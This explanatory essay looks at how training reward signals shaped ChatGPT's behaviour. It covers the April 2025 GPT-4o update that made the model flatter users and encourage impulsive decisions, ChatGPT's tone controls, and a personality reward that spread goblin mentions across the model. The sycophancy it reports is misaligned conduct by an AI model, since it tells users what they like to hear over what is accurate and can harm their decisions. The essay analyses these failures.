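In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. It acknowledges that the relative weights of these signals shape the result, but OpenAI does not publish them.

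OpenAI's update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A developer can thus reduce a principle's influence without changing its weight, by adding another reward that conflicts with it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible but is not a measured effect.

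Having several signals did not help OpenAI notice the problem before release. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, and their results, including those from a trial with users, looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the model because users seemed to like it.

### The settings that users get

ChatGPT users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis to more, less or the default, so they don't have to decide what "70% warm" would mean. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these controls to December 2025. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists no control for honesty, accuracy or safety, so the company still decides those trade-offs. This is a form of steerable pluralism limited to style.

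The help page describes less warmth as a more neutral tone with the same length and completeness, but its examples don't quite fit that description. In the example about preparing for a job interview, the cooler answer recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, and the warmer one leaves out both. These are only illustrations, but they show the kind of side effect that Chang and colleagues measured when they asked models to change one quality of a text.

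The page doesn't explain whether the controls rely on special training or only on added instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the controls probably extend custom instructions, the standing requests that users can write.

OpenAI gave at least one older setting, ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, both a written instruction and its own reward signal in training, as the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains. That signal tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

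OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit of mentioning them. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor, although it never offered the Nerdy setting.

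Separate reward signals made the cause easier to find. Investigators compared how each signal had scored answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and the Nerdy reward stood out. But keeping that reward separate did not confine its effects to users who had chosen the Nerdy setting, because every personality used the same underlying model.
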